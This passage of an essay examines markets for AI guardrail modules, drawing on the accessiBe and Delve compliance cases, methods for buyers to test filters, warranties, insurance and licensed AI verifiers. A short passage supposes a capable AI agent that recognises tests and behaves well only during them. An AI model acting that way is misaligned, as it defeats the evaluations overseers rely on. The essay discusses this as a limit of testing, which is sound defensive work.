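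accessiBe sold accessWidget, an AI-powered overlay that it said could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a proposed settlement with the company. The commission's complaint alleged that the widget did not make all customers' websites compliant, so the claims were false, misleading or unsubstantiated. It also alleged that accessiBe had passed off articles and reviews on other websites as independent opinions and failed to disclose its connections to the reviewers. A buyer who tried to check the company's claims might therefore have mistaken its marketing for independent reviews.

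The commissioners voted 5–0 to accept the settlement. AccessiBe agreed to pay $1 million, which the FTC may use for refunds, and to stop claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any site compliant or keep it compliant. *Beware of AI Accessibility Promises* (Feingold, 2025) records that the order became final on April 21, 2025. Each later violation can cost the company up to $51,744. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on the allegations.

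Lainey Feingold, a lawyer who has represented blind people since 1995, told the FTC that countless blind people, including students, librarians and employees of some of the largest US companies, had described being unable to use websites with overlays. She also said that accessiBe's products interfered with the tools that blind people already use. If so, the widget made some sites worse for the people it was supposed to help. Feingold's account is good evidence that the problem exists, but she has campaigned against overlays since 2020 and doesn't measure how often it happens.

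The order restricts what accessiBe can claim, but it doesn't fix the widget or require the company's customers to fix their sites, so a blind shopper who couldn't use a site in March 2025 could have had the same trouble in May.

#### Sued with the widget installed

Many businesses bought overlays to avoid lawsuits, and some got sued anyway. Feingold cites counts by UsableNet, an accessibility company, of companies sued over accessibility barriers while they had a widget on their site. There were more than 1,000 in 2024 and another 119 in May 2025 alone. The counts cover widgets from any maker, not only accessiBe's.

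The counts show that a widget doesn't guarantee protection from lawsuits, but not whether it raises or lowers the risk. To find that out, one would need to know how many sites use widgets and how often plaintiffs sue similar sites without them. If plaintiffs sued 1% of sites with a widget and 2% of similar sites without one, the widget would have helped its buyers, whether or not it helped blind visitors.

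Liability gives a company a reason to look for a good product, but it doesn't help the company recognise one. According to Anderson, banks improved the security of their cash machines when they had to pay for its failures. Website owners could also be sued if disabled visitors couldn't use their sites, but many bought a product that didn't fix the problem. This is probably because a bank can count the withdrawals it has to refund, while a small business with no blind employees may not know whether its site works with a screen reader.

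The people harmed, however, could tell that something was wrong. At least one of the complaints to the FTC came from Haben Girma, a disabled lawyer and author, rather than a business that had bought the widget.

### The accusations against Delve

A website owner who buys an overlay hopes it will work, but a company that buys a security audit is often buying the report itself. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's security controls, such as who can open its databases and how it responds to a break-in. A Type II report covers how well the controls worked over several months. Companies that sell software to large businesses usually need one to close a sale.

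Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 to help companies get such reports quickly. It raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation and says it has more than 1,700 customers. In March 2026, an anonymous author who claimed to be a former customer accused Delve of faking compliance.

*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) alleges that the company gave customers invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. The accusation relies heavily on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of customers' draft reports. By DeepDelver's count, 494 of the files were SOC 2 reports, and 493 of those contained the same sentence about scanning devices. This counts only reports that shared that sentence, though some later accounts describe it as 493 nearly identical reports. DeepDelver also found other shared passages, some with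 the same grammatical mistakes.

The test results are more troubling than the shared descriptions. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test certain controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. For example, none of the 259 companies had supposedly made a significant change to its key staff or their responsibilities. Even if each company had a 99% chance of making no such change, and the companies were independent of one another, the chance that none of them did would be

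0.99²⁵⁹ ≈ 7%

At a more realistic 95%, the probability would be about two in a million. All 259 reports also used the same sentence about security incidents, with the same word missing.

#### What Delve replied

Delve denies the accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that Delve supplies only software and draft reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It attributes the similar wording to standard lists of controls and the auditors' templates, and says that the ready-made minutes and policies were starting points for customers to edit.

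This is a reasonable explanation for identical descriptions of controls, since many companies do promise the same things, but a weaker one for identical findings about what happened at 259 companies. The leaked files were drafts, though, so the final reports could be sound if the findings were placeholders that the auditors replaced after doing real tests. Comparing the drafts with the signed reports and the auditors' working papers would be a good way to settle this.

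Kaushik apologised to customers in a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, and admitted that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing auditors that didn't meet its standards, offering customers free new audits, and halting automation that touched the auditors' work. He still called the posts a smear campaign and said that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences to steal its data. How somebody obtained the files matters legally but has little bearing on whether the reports were accurate.

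Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Kocalar described this as "parting ways". The removal isn't a finding of fraud. On May 21, Chio wrote in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) that Delve denied the allegations and that they remained unproven. Chio runs a company that helps businesses assess their suppliers and would benefit if those businesses trusted SOC 2 reports less.

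#### What the customers wanted

DeepDelver's account of being a customer is partly a confession, so it is useful even if the central accusation turns out to be false. Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then came down to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test when DeepDelver's company threatened to go to a competitor. DeepDelver's company then adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. Its staff also kept quiet when Delve's software described nonexistent protections to prospective clients.

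Many of those clients also seem to have wanted only the document. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large businesses never looked at the report and "just tick some internal box". Others asked to see the penetration test, which had never taken place, and the company lost several deals. So a worthless report could lose the company business, but only if a buyer checked.

Jeff Brown, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), notes that a Type II report was never a guarantee of security. He thinks hundreds of companies' apparent acceptance of ready-made evidence shows how far they had put speed ahead of working controls. That conclusion depends on the allegations being true, and some Delve customers may have had good security all along. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026), for instance, says that the company's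 controls exist and operate independently of Delve. But if nobody tested those controls properly, Scape's customers can rely only on the company's word.

### How far the comparison with AI modules holds

| Product | Why the buyer wants it | Who else is harmed if it fails | How the failure comes to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accessibility overlay | to avoid lawsuits | disabled visitors | visitors can't use the site |
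| Security audit report | to win business customers | people whose data the company holds | a breach, or a client who asks for the evidence |
| Filter on a shop's chatbot | to avoid costly mistakes, and sometimes to show partners or auditors | customers and strangers | often it doesn't |

An AI filter is more like an accessibility overlay than an audit report, because it is supposed to fix the problem itself. Even a poor filter may still catch the crudest abuse, whereas a worthless audit report prevents nothing. The shop also has some selfish reasons to want a filter that works, since it will notice if the chatbot refunds $24,000 by mistake. The owner of an inaccessible site may never hear from the customers who gave up and left.

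Other differences make AI filters harder to police. A blind shopper knows at once that a site doesn't work, but a person whose address leaked through a chatbot may never find out where the scammer got it. Experts can check a website against WCAG, while there is less agreement about what an AI filter should block. A repaired page also tends to stay accessible until the owner changes it, because nobody is trying to break it. Attackers do try to get past AI filters, so a filter that passed an honest audit may be useless against an attack invented a month later.

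It is also unclear how many companies buy AI filters mainly to satisfy somebody else. A vendor could look for two signs in its own records. One is a jump in sales when a regulator or large customer starts asking whether suppliers have guardrails, with no similar jump after a well-publicised attack. The other is buyers who install a filter, collect the paperwork and never open the logs or adjust the threshold.

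Claims about AI safeguards have already led to lawsuits similar to the accessiBe case. On November 23, 2026, the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia announced separate suits over the chatbot Grok against SpaceX, its social media company X Corp., and the companies formerly known as xAI, which developed Grok. The states allege that the companies told users their safeguards were effective while Grok produced sexualized images of children and of adults who had not consented (Robinson, 2026, *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety*). The allegations concern safeguards that a developer described to its own users, not a module that a vendor sold to a deployer.

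Virginia's case depends entirely on what the companies allegedly misrepresented or concealed. Like the accessiBe order, that approach punishes false promises, so a vendor could reduce its risk by promising less instead of improving its filter. Oregon also challenges some of the design choices. If that part succeeds, companies would have more reason to improve their safeguards and not just their marketing.

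### Whether a compliance market can raise the minimum

The best counterargument is that many companies would do nothing if nobody asked for proof. In the shop example, even the weak filter prevented $20,000 of harm for $3,000. If a company with no protection installs the filter because the marketplace demands an audit, people are better off, however cynical the company's motives.

The harm comes from companies that would otherwise have bought something better. Each company that moves from no filter to the weak one prevents $20,000 of harm, while each that replaces the effective filter with the weak one allows an extra $100,000. With those figures, and companies of equal size, the audit requirement reduces total harm if it brings in more than five new users for every company that downgrades. A requirement aimed at small shops could easily meet that condition, but one aimed at a few frontier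 developers probably wouldn't, because most of them already have safeguards.

Even DeepDelver's account gives this reply some support. Besides the allegedly fake evidence, it describes each employee spending about two hours on individual tasks, including a background check, security training and changing laptop security settings. Some of that was probably useful, and the company might not have done it if it hadn't needed a certificate.

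The same account suggests that what clients ask for makes the difference. The company did little about its missing protections while clients accepted the report. When some asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, it tried to do the work properly, but couldn't finish in time to save all the deals.

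## How a buyer can test a module

The clients who asked DeepDelver's company for its penetration test learned more than those who only filed the audit report. A company buying a filter can go further by testing it on its own system before relying on it.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers of frontier models a five-step procedure. They state what their safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all of this is enough. An online shop can follow the same steps in the same order with much less paperwork.

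### Name the harm and the asset

"Safe" is too vague to test, but the shop can test a specific requirement, such as that a customer cannot get another customer's address out of the chatbot, even by hiding instructions in a document. This requirement specifies the asset (addresses), the harm (a leak) and the attacker (a customer with no inside access). The shop should also decide before testing what result would persuade it to buy, because it could easily adjust the pass mark later to suit a favourite product.

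Some products will drop out before any testing. Zeltser (2026), in *Five Questions to Answer Before Buying an AI Security Product*, suggests that buyers ask:

- which AI asset the product protects, since some "AI security" products use AI to protect ordinary networks
- whether it works alone or only as part of a larger platform
- which features are available today and which are only planned
- whether the company already owns something that does the same job
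- what evidence supports each claim, and how much checking is left to the buyer

For guardrails, Zeltser also asks in the earlier field guide where the product inspects traffic, which data leave the company, and what happens to the chatbot when the vendor's service goes down. The answer to the first question can reveal a gap, such as the unchecked damage report. For the third, the shop should know before an outage whether every message will get through unchecked or the chatbot will stop answering. It can find out by disconnecting the filter from a test copy of the chatbot.

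### Collect cases the vendor has not seen

The harmful cases can come from past incidents, complaints, and attempts that staff write themselves. The harmless ones should include messages that could be mistaken for harmful ones, such as a message containing a 16-digit order number or a customer quoting an abusive courier. Two people should label each case separately, before they see the module's result. If they often disagree, the shop hasn't defined the harm clearly enough.

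A held-out test may not stay held out if the module runs on the vendor's servers. HiddenLayer's *End User License Agreement* (2026), which covers the security company's filter for running AI systems, lets the company use customers' data to improve its software. Cases that the shop sends in March could therefore influence the version it tests in June, so it should keep some back for the next round. The agreement also restricts the use of real credit card and health data, so invented card numbers are safer for testing.

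### Run every case with and without the module

A module's detection rate can overstate how much harm it prevents, because the model would have refused many of the harmful requests anyway. Suppose the shop runs 300 harmful cases without the module, and the chatbot does something harmful in 60 of them. The module flags 270 of the 300, a detection rate of 90%. But with the module switched on, 18 of the 60 still end in harm, so it prevents 42 of the 60, or 70%. This is lower than the detection rate because the module's misses are concentrated among the cases that the model also fails to refuse.

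The shop should test the whole system, with the payment software in test mode, to catch problems such as the masked order number that led to the wrong refund. It should run each case several times, since a language model can answer the same message differently each time. It should also run the harmless cases with and without the module, and count how many complaints the chatbot settles each way.

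A trial version may not be enough for this. HiddenLayer doesn't allow customers to use its trials in live operation, and warns that they may perform worse than the commercial product. A comparison on a random half of real chats would therefore need a paid licence. Before relying on trial results, the shop should ask the vendor whether the trial is the same version it sells.

The buyer can use the same runs to measure delay and cost. A low average delay can hide a few very slow replies. If a filter usually adds 20 milliseconds but adds three seconds to one reply in 100, about 100 of the shop's 10,000 daily messages will get a noticeably slow answer. The cost includes the vendor's fee, any extra computing, staff time spent on alarms, and sales lost when the filter blocks honest customers.

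### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a million requests include 100 harmful ones. A module with a 90% detection rate catches 90 of them. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real.

On a test with 500 harmful and 500 harmless cases, the same module would raise 455 alarms, and 450 of them, or 99%, would be real. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure even though almost every alarm at the shop would be false.

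| Detection rate | False positive rate | Real alarms per million requests | False alarms per million requests | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Perfect detection hardly changes the share of real alarms, whereas cutting the false positive rate changes it a great deal.

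Whether 9,999 false alarms are too many depends on what an alarm does. If each alarm blocks the customer, the shop turns away 9,999 honest requests to stop 90 harmful ones. If an employee spends two minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 336 hours. But if each alarm only triggers a second, more expensive automatic check, the shop runs that check on about 1% of its traffic, which is probably affordable. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers work this way.

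The shop can estimate the false positive rate by running last month's chats through the module and reading a random sample of the ones it flags. It can't find the misses that way. In the example, the 10 missed requests are among about 990,000 that the module passed, so someone who read 1,000 of those at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding any. The shop therefore has to write or collect harmful cases for the test.

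### What 300 clean results show

Suppose the module catches all 300 harmful cases. Its miss rate could still be above zero, because a module that misses a few attacks will sometimes have a good day. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching all 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

If a module misses none of 300 test cases, the result supports a miss rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of cases gives this upper limit approximately. A hundred cases with no misses support only a rate below about 3%, and a claim of less than 0.1% needs about 3,000. If the module misses three of the 300, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.6%.

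This arithmetic holds only if the cases are independent. If a tester thinks of ten attacks and rewords each one 30 times, the shop has 300 messages but perhaps only ten independent tests. With ten clean results, the miss rate could be as high as 26%.

A test result applies only to cases of the kind tested. Testing a module on 300 attempts to extract an address in English is little help in judging how it will handle attempts in Igbo, or attempts to get a false refund. Even if the module flags none of 300 harmless messages, its false positive rate may still be close to 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless requests.

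The shop should also be careful about small differences between products. Suppose module A catches 270 of the 300 cases and module B catches 279. The shop should look at the cases that only one of them caught. If B caught 20 that A missed, and A caught 11 that B missed, two equally good modules would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so the shop might reasonably choose the cheaper one.

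### Let people who know the module attack it

So far the test has used a fixed list of cases, but an attacker who fails can try again. So the shop should have a few people try to get past the module. It should tell them which version of the module it uses, what the module is meant to block and where the threshold is, because some real attackers will know much of this, particularly if the module is free to download.

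A detection rate means little here, because a tester who finds one wording that works can lower the rate by repeating it. Testers should instead record how long the first success takes, how many different methods work, and whether the chatbot's answer is useful to an attacker. They should also attack the chatbot without the module. If they get an address in 20 minutes without it and six hours with it, the module has made the attack much harder. If they can't break the unprotected chatbot either, they may not be skilled enough for the test. This comparison partly answers Grigg's worry that a hired burglar might be incompetent.

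Companies now sell this kind of testing. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC, an insurance start-up, combines insurance, a written standard, and audits that try to make AI agents leak data or behave dangerously. AIUC compares this to car crash tests, which independent bodies run instead of the manufacturers. Grigg argued in 2008 that Underwriters' Laboratory, the American body that tests electrical products, was a poor model for security because attackers adapt to standard tests. This objection seems right about any fixed list of attacks. It is weaker against auditors who invent new attacks for each customer, though they can still only try the attacks they think of.

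A buyer needs the seller's written permission before testing a module. Palo Alto Networks' *End User License Agreement* (2025), which covers all the security company's products, forbids customers to reverse-engineer a product's methods or disrupt its performance, and a determined tester might do both.

### Repeat the test after each update

A test result can go out of date when the vendor updates the module, the developer changes the model, or the shop gives its chatbot a new tool. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment even without such changes, because people keep inventing jailbreaks. Harbor, a start-up that monitors and insures AI agents, says it measures an agent again whenever the agent's model, tools or data change (Insurance Journal, *Harbor Emerges from Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*, 2026).

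A buyer may not be able to avoid retesting by staying on a version it trusts. HiddenLayer's warranty, for example, applies only if the customer has promptly installed every update. A sensible routine is to rerun the old test cases to see whether anything that used to work has broken, and to add new ones that the vendor can't have trained on. Running a few known attacks every morning would also show whether somebody has switched the filter off.

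### What the module is worth

Test results become more useful to a buyer when it can turn them into money. Grigg gives a formula for this:

benefit = *Cp*(*S* + *s* − *sS*)

Here *C* is the average cost of an incident and *p* is its probability, so *Cp* is the expected loss without the module. The module cuts the cost of an incident by a share *S* and the probability by a share *s*.

Suppose the shop expects to lose $20,000 a year. The module halves the probability of an incident and reduces the severity of the remaining ones by a fifth. Then

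benefit = $20,000 × (0.2 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2) = $12,000

The shop can't simply add 50% and 20%, because it saves the extra fifth only on incidents that still happen.

Grigg's formula leaves out false positives. If the module wrongly blocks 50 customers a day and each wrong block costs the shop 20 cents on average, the shop loses $3,650 a year. The module is then worth $8,350 to the shop, before subtracting its price and the other running costs. It may be worth far more to everyone else, since the shop's $20,000 was a tenth of the total harm in the earlier example.

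#### Rare and severe harms

The shop can estimate all four numbers from its own records for common mistakes such as wrong refunds, but it may know none of them for a rare disaster. A $20 million incident with a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year also gives an expected loss of $20,000. But if the true chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $200,000, and if it is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $2,000. A shop that doesn't know the true chance may not be able to tell whether the module is worth its price.

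A buyer can learn little from a module's clean record. By the same arithmetic as for the 300 cases, it would take about 3,000 disaster-free years of operation, added up across similar companies, to support a yearly probability of disaster below one in 1,000. The models and the attackers would have changed long before then. Staged attacks give some evidence about *s*, the cut in probability, but not about how often real attackers will try. Grigg gives the example of a missile defence system priced at nearly $8 billion. Nobody has ever fired an intercontinental missile in an attack, so it is hard to say whether the system is worth its price or nothing.

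### What a warranty can reveal

A warranty can signal quality because, unlike a certificate, it costs the vendor more if the product is bad. In *Cyber warranties*, Woods and Moore read the terms of 15 warranties that came with ordinary security products to check whether they worked this way.

Ten of the 15 promised only to repair or replace defective hardware or software, so the customer bore the loss if an attacker got in. Of the other five, four paid for some costs of an attack, such as notifying customers and hiring investigators, and one paid only ransoms. None covered regulators' fines or claims by other people who were harmed, so the shop's customers would have got nothing from any of them.

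The exclusions were more informative than the promises. A company that reviewed source code didn't cover attacks through previously unknown weaknesses, acknowledging the limits of such a review. A backup service excluded breaches that involved weak or stolen passwords. A monitoring company covered only attacks by highly skilled, persistent groups, which puzzled Woods and Moore because cruder attacks should be easier to detect. One vendor required customers to give up control of the product's settings, presumably because it didn't trust them to configure it.

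Woods and Moore conclude that these warranties shifted too little risk to vendors to fix the market, but did discourage vendors from exaggerating. That seems a fair reading of the terms. Woods and Moore didn't study prices, so they couldn't rule out that vendors of weak products charged more to cover warranty claims.

#### Warranties on AI products

The standard terms from HiddenLayer and Palo Alto Networks look like the ten weaker warranties. HiddenLayer promises that its software will substantially match its documentation, and if it doesn't, the customer's only remedy is repair or replacement. The definition of documentation excludes sales and marketing material, so the promise doesn't cover a detection rate that appears only in a brochure. In most cases, HiddenLayer also limits its total liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Palo Alto Networks offers to correct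 the product or, failing that, give a partial refund. It doesn't promise protection against all threats.

Some vendors now back their modules with a warranty. Private AI sells a module that finds and removes personal information from text, which makes it a true bolt-on. Private AI (2024) announced that an independent evaluation had found the module effective, and that the insurance specialist Armilla and the insurers Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer were backing it with a warranty. Armilla's *PII Redaction Vendor*, a case study of such a product, describes a guarantee that lets the vendor offer customers financial compensation if the model underperforms, and presents it as a way to close sales faster.

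A module that removes names from documents is probably the easiest kind to guarantee. If a customer and a vendor disagree about whether it removed 99% of the names from 10,000 documents, they can settle the dispute by counting. Resistance to jailbreaks is harder to define, and there is less evidence of warranties for it. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* describes a warranty that covered resistance to jailbreaking and to leaks of sensitive data, for an assistant built for a bank's financial advisers. But Armilla doesn't name the bank or give the required score, and the product was a whole assistant, not a separate filter.

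Some ordinary cybersecurity products come with similar guarantees. Munich Re lists one for BforeAI's attack-prediction software among its case studies. Root Evidence offers a guarantee of up to $5 million on a scanner that looks for software weaknesses, and allows one claim in 12 months.

Before relying much on a warranty, the shop should ask what score triggers a payment, who measures it and on which cases, what the maximum payment is, and what the shop must do to stay covered. A promise of 95% accuracy on the vendor's own test set is worth much less than the same promise on the shop's held-out cases.

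#### Insurance for the buyer

A deployer can also buy insurance, whichever module it uses. From January 1, 2027, Cowbell will offer a policy to US businesses that use AI agents. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that the policy may cover money lost through manipulated payments and claims by other people, including some for discrimination or injury. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* advertises limits of up to $25 million per customer and $5 million per model. Older policies may be less dependable. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that policies which don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims.

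The prices of these policies could be evidence that a particular filter works, though the policies themselves aren't. The shop could ask an insurer for quotes with and without the module. If the module lowers the premium from $9,000 to $7,000, an insurer with its own money at stake thinks it helps. Harbor similarly argues for selling controls and insurance together, because a company that pays for losses has a reason to make its controls work.

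For now, such a discount would be weak evidence. Harbor itself says that insurers lack the claims history to price the risk of AI agents, so an underwriter may be relying on a checklist, or on the vendor's marketing material, as in Hubback's interviews.

### Contracts that keep results secret

If a buyer's careful test shows that a module misses half the attacks, other buyers would benefit from knowing, but the contract may forbid the buyer to tell them. Palo Alto Networks doesn't let customers publish "any benchmark, performance or comparison tests" of its products. Its agreement limits most claims for direct damages to $1 million or the price of the product, whichever is greater. That limit doesn't apply to customers who break the rules on use, which include the ban on publishing tests.

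HiddenLayer treats the results of its customers' tests as its own confidential information. A customer may share the results with people such as its auditors and insurers, if they need to know and keep them confidential, but not with other buyers.

Vendors have some good reasons to restrict the publication of test results. A customer who sets the threshold badly can publish an unfair score, and attackers can copy a bypass from a detailed report. But requiring customers to give the vendor 60 days to respond and to leave out working attacks would deal with most of these problems. A complete ban hides good evidence that a product is weak while leaving the vendor free to publish its own favourable results, which keeps the market closer to Akerlof's market for lemons.

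The shop can ask for a different contract before it signs. A separate agreement signed by both sides overrides HiddenLayer's standard terms. The shop could ask for permission to attack the module and to share overall detection and false positive rates. A small customer may not get either, but it can consider a refusal when comparing vendors. Free modules have an advantage because outsiders such as Young have been able to test them and publish the results.

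### Sharing the cost of a test

A full test may cost a small shop more than the module. If a test costs $10,000 and 20 shops each test the same filter, they spend $200,000 in total. They could instead share one $20,000 test that is twice as thorough, and each would pay $1,000.

Pooling also gives the shops a larger sample. If each shop can collect only 150 harmful cases and the filter misses none of them, that result supports a miss rate below about 2%. If the filter misses none of the 3,000 cases from all 20 shops, the result supports a rate below about 0.1%, as long as the cases are independent and the shops use the filter in similar ways. The group should still report results for each shop, because a filter that works for 19 clothing shops might fail at the one that sells kitchen knives.

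Woods and Moore note that commercial sensitivity keeps organisations from pooling information about how well security products work. A company that reveals an attack may also be blamed for it. A trade association could collect the cases, remove names and addresses, and publish only totals. It could also negotiate with vendors for permission to share the results, since a vendor that would ignore a request from one shop may agree to avoid losing 20.

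The association would have to keep the cases secret from vendors and replace them regularly. It might also have trouble reusing an existing test. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a shared AI safety benchmark called AILuminate, but its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results. That probably stops vendors from advertising a flattering score on part of the test, but it would also stop 20 shops from running the test themselves and publishing what they found. Licensed verifiers could do the same work for a whole industry.

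### Failures that no buyer's test will find

A buyer can't test for an attack that nobody has invented. Repeating the test shortens the time a new attack goes unnoticed, but the attack may still harm people before the next test. A buyer also can't test for a harm it hasn't thought of. If a shop's list of harms covers leaks, refunds and insults, the test won't reveal whether its chatbot gives worse answers to customers who write in poor English.

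Some harmful requests, such as a task split across ten accounts, look harmless in every message the shop can see. The people labeling the cases would mark each piece as harmless, so the module would be scored as correct for letting it through.

Staged tests could also fail with a very capable AI agent. If the agent can tell a test from real work, it may behave well during tests. A monitor's clean record would then be weak evidence about what happens later.

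One shop's test also can't measure the risk that a single new attack will get past every company using the same module.

Finally, the test holds the shop's behaviour fixed, so it can't show whether the manager will offset the safety gain by letting the chatbot handle more refunds.

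## How regulators could make the market reward modules that work

Unlike a single shop, a regulator can test a module without the vendor's permission, collect failure reports from every company that uses it, and change what companies get credit for. The shop in the earlier example would buy a weak filter if that were enough to pass an audit, and an effective one if the audit required it. So on the third view of this market, the rules around a cheap module matter more than its price.

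### Private regulators with public targets

Hadfield and Clark (2026) develop this view most fully in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which any such scheme would regulate. They start from two problems. Governments don't know enough to write detailed technical rules for AI and keep them current. Industry bodies do, but nobody elected them, and many of the choices are political, such as how much discrimination to tolerate in hiring software.

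One proposal is to divide regulation between the government and private regulators. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can work out how to achieve it. Companies have to hire a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete on price and convenience, but they aren't supposed to compete on how much safety they deliver, because a regulator that misses the government's target can lose its licence.

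Suppose a state decides that retail chatbots may leak at most five customers' addresses per million conversations. One private regulator makes its clients install a particular guard model and tests it every week. Another samples chat logs. A third bars chatbots from looking up addresses. If the third regulator meets the target at half the price, shops will move to it, and the guard model's vendor will lose sales.

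In this example, the private regulator judges the guard model for thousands of shops, so no shop has to know how to do it. The regulator loses its business if it judges badly. This is the strongest argument that rules could make cheap modules useful, because this arrangement replaces a buyer who wants a certificate with one that needs the module to work.

The argument is weaker for disasters. Hadfield and Clark's own detailed example is testing whether AI models help terrorists make biological weapons. Developers would have to hire a licensed company to attack their models. Regulators can't wait for bioweapon attacks to show whether the testing works, so government-appointed experts would judge whether each testing company's methods justify high confidence, and would add specific measurements later. This is a sensible way to start, but the experts would have very few outcomes to check the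 methods against.

Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that the market needs enough customers. If only two or three companies build a type of AI, they can't support several competing regulators. This is a reason to use the scheme for deployers, of which there are thousands, rather than for frontier developers.

Hadfield and Clark also warn of cases where governments relied on private checks and then neglected to supervise them. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the law shielded them from liability for wrong ratings. The US aviation regulator's oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes. They think a government would find it easier to supervise five or ten private regulators than 1,000 companies, but it would still need money, technical staff and the will to revoke a licence.

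### Independent verification organizations

Legislators have taken up the version called the independent verification organization, or IVO, a private body that government licenses to certify AI developers or systems against safety goals. An IVO has a narrower role than Hadfield and Clark's private regulator, which could also set rules and collect fines. The nonprofit Fathom has drafted model legislation and promotes the idea to states.

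| Place | What the measure does | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connecticut | voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs | enacted, due to start in July 2027 |
| Virginia | orders a state commission to study IVOs | enacted |
| California (SB 813) | would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits | failed |
| US Congress (FRONTIER Act) | would make the largest developers hire a licensed IVO | in House committees when last listed, in September |

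The table follows AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* and, for the bill in Congress, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot program that ends in June 2030. *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) set out the terms, and a later bill replaced them with "substantially similar" ones, according to the legislature's own analysis (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). An organization that wants to join has to list the risks it will check, define an acceptable level for each, and propose measurements and targets. The state's consumer protection department then approves or rejects the organization.

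In the text, each applicant proposes its own safety goals, and the department can only choose among the proposals it receives or negotiate over them. This gives the state a smaller role than Fathom describes, since Fathom says the state sets the goals. Verifiers could end up with different definitions of acceptable risk, and a developer could apply to the one whose definition is easiest to meet.

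A certified company gets a modest reward. If it is sued over an injury or property damage, it can show the court its certificate, but only if the certificate covers that type of harm. It can't use the certificate in a case brought by the state's lawyers, and it loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required fix. These limits partly answer Anderson's worry that certificates hurt users in court. They also leave an odd gap, because a verifier may certify protection against privacy harms, but that certificate apparently wouldn't help a shop sued by a customer over a leaked address unless the customer also claims injury or property damage.

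The department can drop a verifier if a model it certified causes the harm the verifier was meant to prevent, and if that happened because of a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. This is close to Hadfield and Clark's idea of licensing by results. But the department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after it starts, when there may be few harms to count.

The federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is much stricter. It would require the largest developers to give a licensed IVO access to their staff, records and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer therefore couldn't hide its failures and publish its one pass, as the guard vendor with five laboratories could.

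Both measures mainly concern AI models and the companies that develop them. A verifier would examine a bolt-on module only as one safeguard among others. A law aimed at the module market would need to license bodies that test filters, require the results to be published by product and version, and override contracts that forbid such tests.

### Who hires the verifier

The essay in AI Frontiers objects that developers would usually choose and pay the organizations that certify them. An IVO that denies a client certification may lose that client. Evaluators under the Common Criteria and the auditors in the Delve affair were in the same position.

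The FRONTIER Act tries to limit conflicts of interest in a separate yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The bill bans the auditor and the developer from having a financial stake in each other, and bans payments that depend on the result. These rules stop crude bribery, but an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the developer.

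The bill also gives licensed IVOs almost complete immunity from lawsuits if a model they assessed causes a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would assess a frontier model if one mistake could bankrupt them, but the immunity repeats a feature of the credit rating system that Hadfield and Clark cite as a warning. The bill's main safeguards against a lax IVO are the licence and a yearly report by Congress's audit office on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry.

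The institute's alternative is mandatory liability insurance, under which an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates a developer's risk. This approach has its own difficulties, discussed below.

Kristian Stout (2026) raises a different objection in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*: verifiers need licences, access to private systems, and the power to demand information and withdraw certificates. A scheme that looks like a market therefore depends on a strong public authority. The FRONTIER Act, for example, includes penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation and a power to suspend a dangerous model by emergency order.

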